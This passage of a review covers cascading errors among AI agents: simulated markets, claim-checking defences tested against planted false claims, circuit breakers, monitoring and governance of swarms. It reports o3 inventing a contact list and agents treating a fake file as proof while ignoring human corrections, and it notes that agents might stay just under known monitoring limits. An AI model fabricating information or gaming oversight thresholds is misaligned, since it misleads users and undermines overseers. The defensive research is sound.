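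Kohli built a simulated stock market to find out when AI advisers would make a crash worse. The advisers are agents that follow fixed rules, not language models, but Kohli used measurements of real language models to set how similar the agents' views are. Each agent forms a view of which shares will do well, checks its client's risk and trades. Returns come from the records of 20 large US companies. The main measure is how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases.

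That fall was about 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% when they managed 15%. It didn't increase when more agents used the same provider. Agents with the same view mostly sell one share to buy another, which crowds them into the same companies but has little effect on the market as a whole. The market-wide selling came from automatic safety rules, such as cutting a client's holdings when prices become volatile. The agents' speed also made the falls larger, at about 1.5 to 1.9 times those with traditional automated advisers, which had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days.

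Kohli also concludes that relying on a few models causes crowding in individual shares, but the evidence for this is weaker. Crowding increased when agents traded more boldly on their views. Spreading the agents over ten equal providers reduced crowding by only about 5% when they traded boldly and by about 1% when they traded more cautiously. The second reduction is not clearly different from zero.

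Concentration mattered most when only one provider's agents received false information. Five days of false information lowered the market by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% if it served 10%. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how the agents were divided among them. Similarly, in Yu and colleagues' experiments, an error in the input all agents shared did far more damage than one that entered through a single agent.

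Kohli then tested remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A limit on agents' trading when it surges | 35% smaller |
| Different settings for each agent's safety rules | 52% smaller |
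| The last three combined | 63% smaller |

The combination of remedies had no measurable cost to clients, and it roughly halved the damage from false information that reached every provider. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the agents deepened the crash by about 8.6 percentage points without the remedies and by 2.5 with them, although the second figure is very uncertain.

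Nagaraj and Lee argue that regulators need to limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. Kohli disputes part of this, because adding providers did not reduce market-wide selling. They disagree largely because they assume different shared weaknesses. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the shared AI model itself fails. Kohli's agents get their safety rules from the same formulas whichever provider they use, so switching providers could hardly have made their selling less synchronised. If agents chose their own rules, copies of one model might choose the same ones, as Anthropic's agents chose the same branch name. Dependence on one model could then also cause market-wide selling.

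The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice loans. It also warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, and that many firms could lose a service at the same time if they relied on a few AI suppliers.

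A year later, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that would present a systemic risk. But she said the risk was likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. The Bank was working with other countries' authorities on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would start to herd.

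## Proposed ways to prevent or contain cascades

Hammond and colleagues describe most remedies in only a sentence or two, as directions for research. Other researchers have since built and tested a few of them, mostly those a company can apply to its own agents.

### Checking claims between agents

The most direct remedy is to check what agents tell each other. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand over work on a form with fixed fields instead of in free text. In their example, an office chatbot asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Empty fields on a form would have made it stop and ask. Forms are simple to add, but they catch missing information better than false information. A form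 would have accepted the misread invoice, because 12,000 is a valid amount, unless someone had also set an upper limit.

Xie and colleagues built a program that also checks the content of messages. It intercepts every message between agents, splits it into single claims and compares each one with a record of confirmed claims and their origins. The program lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to the sender for rewriting, along with the evidence. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it drops the contradicted claims so that work can continue.

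Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it, and the operator chooses how to treat them. In "Speed" mode, the program passes them on with a warning label. In "Balanced" mode, it checks those from hubs, such as agents that summarise or make decisions, against outside evidence. In "Strict" mode, it checks them all. In the model of how errors spread, this lowers β and raises δ but leaves the links unchanged.

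The researchers tested the defence on three frameworks by planting false claims, some stated plainly and some disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. They measured the defence's use of time and of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

| Defence | Final output free of the false claim | Output also usable | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
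| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The paper's main claim is that the defence prevents infection of the final output in at least 89% of runs, but this figure is an average over nine settings. In the worst setting, Speed mode blocked only 58% of claims disguised as company policy. Speed mode's average falls to 86% if plain claims are excluded, since these seldom reached the final output even without a defence. That is still a large improvement, because only about 2% of undefended runs in a separate test stayed clean. The undefended runs used about 7,400 tokens each, so the defence seems to multiply token use by roughly three to eight.

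The filter on whole messages kept false claims out of most outputs, but largely by stopping the work, which is why the "usable" column matters. Detection alone isn't enough either. With the checks on but blocking turned off, only 3% of runs stayed clean.

The defence would probably do worse in ordinary use. Speed mode uses no outside evidence, so it can block a claim only if the claim contradicts something already in the record. The other two modes rely on a knowledge base that the researchers built, and a company whose agents deal with new facts all day would have less to check them against. The simulated attackers also didn't adapt to the defence.

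Knowing where a claim came from also helps when agents share files. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named after the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people kept telling them it wasn't real. A label showing the file's creator and source could have exposed the mistake.

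### Protecting hubs and limiting links

In the star-shaped frameworks, errors spread much further from the hub than from a worker, so an operator with a limited budget should protect the hubs first. Hammond and colleagues likewise recommend stronger security for the systems on which many others depend. Balanced mode follows this approach and gives almost the same protection as Strict mode for about half the tokens. But Xie and colleagues didn't compare Balanced mode with checking the same number of randomly chosen claims, so the saving may not come from choosing hubs.

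Operators can also separate parts of a network. Reid and colleagues suggest restricting agents to approved channels and giving each one only the permissions it needs. These permissions limit what a misled agent can do, though they don't stop a false claim from spreading. But separation has drawbacks. In the example of ten banks, two isolated groups contained a large shock but suffered more from a small one. Isolated groups of agents likewise can't correct each other's mistakes.

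Hammond and colleagues also suggest limiting how many agents interact, either by technical means or by charging for interactions, as some cities charge drivers at busy times. The support for this is theoretical. In the model of spread, errors die out in a network of any size if each agent has few enough links, so limiting links per agent would do more to stop errors spreading than limiting the number of agents.

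### Making agents less alike

To prevent correlated failures, Hammond and colleagues propose using different models, watching for agents that behave alike, and releasing updates gradually. For the most important systems, they suggest that regulators might control whether updates happen at the same time.

The evidence that mixing models helps is modest. In Kohli's simulated market, adding providers did not measurably reduce market-wide falls. The invented list spread through the AI Village even though its models came from several companies. Reid and colleagues also cite a study of over 350 models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

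A diverse group may also include weaker models. Suppose three copies of a model vote on an answer. Each copy is right 90% of the time and they always make the same mistakes, so the vote is also right 90% of the time. Replacing two of the copies with different models, whose mistakes are independent, helps only if each of those models is right more than 75% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time, the vote's accuracy rises to about 93%; if they are right 70% of the time, it falls to about 87%. If the models share some mistakes, the replacements have to be even more accurate to help.

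Gradual updates involve a similar trade-off. An operator that updates a tenth of its agents each day can catch a faulty update after it has reached only a tenth of them. But if the update closes a security hole, half the agents are still vulnerable after five days, which may be long enough for an attack to spread from agent to agent. The operator could send urgent fixes to every agent at once, but then a faulty fix would reach them all.

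A company can choose the models for its own agents, but not for the outside agents it deals with. It may not know which models those agents use unless a shared agreement requires their owners to disclose it.

### Stopping a cascade under way

A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when a measured quantity passes a limit, as in the five-second trading pause that preceded the recovery in 2010. Hammond and colleagues propose that agents similarly pause, or return to their earlier strategies, when a system's behaviour crosses a threshold. Most networks of agents have no measure comparable to the prices and orders that an exchange can monitor.

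Reid and colleagues suggest several possible triggers. An operator could limit how fast a single agent acts, how often it uses a tool or how many resources it consumes. A marketplace could watch for many customers' agents switching supplier at once, or for sellers' prices that move together. These triggers would catch a surge like the 2.4 million requests from Anthropic's agents, but they would miss the invoice error because a wrong figure doesn't make agents do more work.

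Another possible trigger is the number of agents relying on a claim that nobody has confirmed, which an operator could count from a record like the one in Xie and colleagues' defence. No one has tested this, and it could cause false alarms because true news spreads in the same way. Even a breaker that is wrong only once in a thousand checks would halt work more than once a day if it checked the network every minute. Raising the limit would reduce false alarms but let more cascades through. Reid and colleagues add that agents might learn to stay just below a known limit, so a marketplace should keep some of its triggers secret.

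Halting the agents doesn't remove the error. An operator can save copies of the agents' state during a long task and restore the last one made before the error, but this requires knowing when the error entered. Restoring an agent also won't bring back money it has already paid to another company. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest a cooling-off period before deals between companies become final. The delay would add some of the slack that Perrow found missing in tightly coupled systems, but it would sacrifice speed, which is often the reason for using agents.

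### Seeing the network

Many of these measures work only if someone knows how the agents are connected. Hammond and colleagues propose measuring how often AI systems interact only with each other, where agents form clusters, and which agents are central. They also suggest unique identifiers for agents and "ecosystem graphs", which map how models, data and applications depend on each other. These graphs could show that many apparently separate services rely on the same model.

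An agent's identifier is most useful if it can be traced to an owner. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The technical standards for identifying agents already exist, but no widely trusted body issues the identifiers.

Simulations could show how a network behaves before anyone deploys it. Running a large population of the best models would cost too much, so Hammond and colleagues suggest training smaller models to imitate them in a narrow setting. They doubt this will be easy, because a simulation has to be accurate enough to make predictions and simple enough to analyse.

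Anthropic's experiments support that doubt, because groups using Claude Mythos 5 were far better at combining scattered facts than groups using its other models. Substituting a cheaper model that is worse at combining evidence could make a network look much more prone to error than it is. Companies with only a few agents can avoid this problem by testing the real ones. Reid and colleagues recommend planting faults where agents hand over work, then measuring whether the system contains or amplifies them. Each test must be repeated many times because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

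### Who can act

The available remedies depend on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations follow shared rules, or agents meet in an open environment with no central authority.

An organisation that governs all its agents can use any of the measures above. Reid and colleagues name three conditions that make cascades of errors ("cascading reliability failures") more likely: agents hand over work in free text, they share a model, and nobody checks the final result against the original request. The organisation can change all three itself. Checking the final result is probably the easiest place to start because it doesn't require knowing how the error spread, but it comes too late if agents have already acted on the error.

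When several organisations share a marketplace, an error can pass from one company's agent to another's without either company seeing the whole path. The marketplace can require common message formats, joint tests, incident reports and compatible logs. Some misunderstandings will remain because two companies may mean different things by the same "deadline" field.

In an open environment, a company can restrict its own agents and treat everything they receive from outside as untrusted, but it can't make others do the same. A cascade could spread through a shared service, such as a public directory of tools, and no single operator could halt it. Reid and colleagues write that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan for this, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it shut down a shared service.

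In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that a few platforms will control their own agents tightly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. He suggests dividing powers among several institutions, as markets do.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, held a workshop in Paris in 2026 that led to a memo on principles and thresholds for governing such systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* lists its five areas for action:

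- **Identify:** agent identifiers and registries of models.
- **Evaluate:** tests of how agents behave when they interact with other systems.
- **Monitor:** continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of the agents.
- **Report:** ways to report incidents before they become wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards.

Incentives are the main addition to the 2025 proposals on networks. They could influence companies that aren't covered by shared technical rules. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a company that keeps no logs. Liability may be harder to apply because, as Reid and colleagues point out, harm can result from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive.

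Most measures already in use are ones a company can apply alone. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted set narrow tasks and strict limits for customer-facing agents, and had people review the work of internal agents. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logs of what each agent did. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a payment system in Australia that lets merchants and banks recognise when an agent is buying something.

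Xie and colleagues' defence is still a research prototype. Cross-platform circuit breakers, monitoring of whole open networks, and a trusted issuer of agent identifiers remain proposals.

### Whether to ban large swarms

Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that governments should outlaw large swarms (groups of agents working together). Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, doesn't oppose them in general but thinks they need human oversight, which he considers possible for perhaps fewer than ten at a time. Wright (2026) reports in *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* that other experts also want stricter rules.

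Davenport's concern about oversight is well founded. Reid and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests start approving them by reflex. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload. If requests exceed the cap, the operator would have to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Low-risk actions that can be undone wouldn't need human review. This limits what agents do without supervision, however many there are.

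The case against a ban rests on what large groups of agents can achieve. Davenport's own example is OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents to solve a long-standing mathematics problem. Mathematics is a favourable case because people or software can check a proof however many agents worked on it, whereas a swarm that makes payments has no such final check. Large groups can also be more accurate. In an example from Niu and colleagues, an agent needed more sources to reach 90% accuracy than a limit of ten agents would allow.

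A ban based on size would also miss many untested links. Ten companies could each run nine agents and together form a network of 90 without any company breaking the rule. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that safety will depend on the environment that agents share. Rules for shared marketplaces and tools would cover all 90 agents, but unlike a simple limit on numbers, they would require companies to cooperate.
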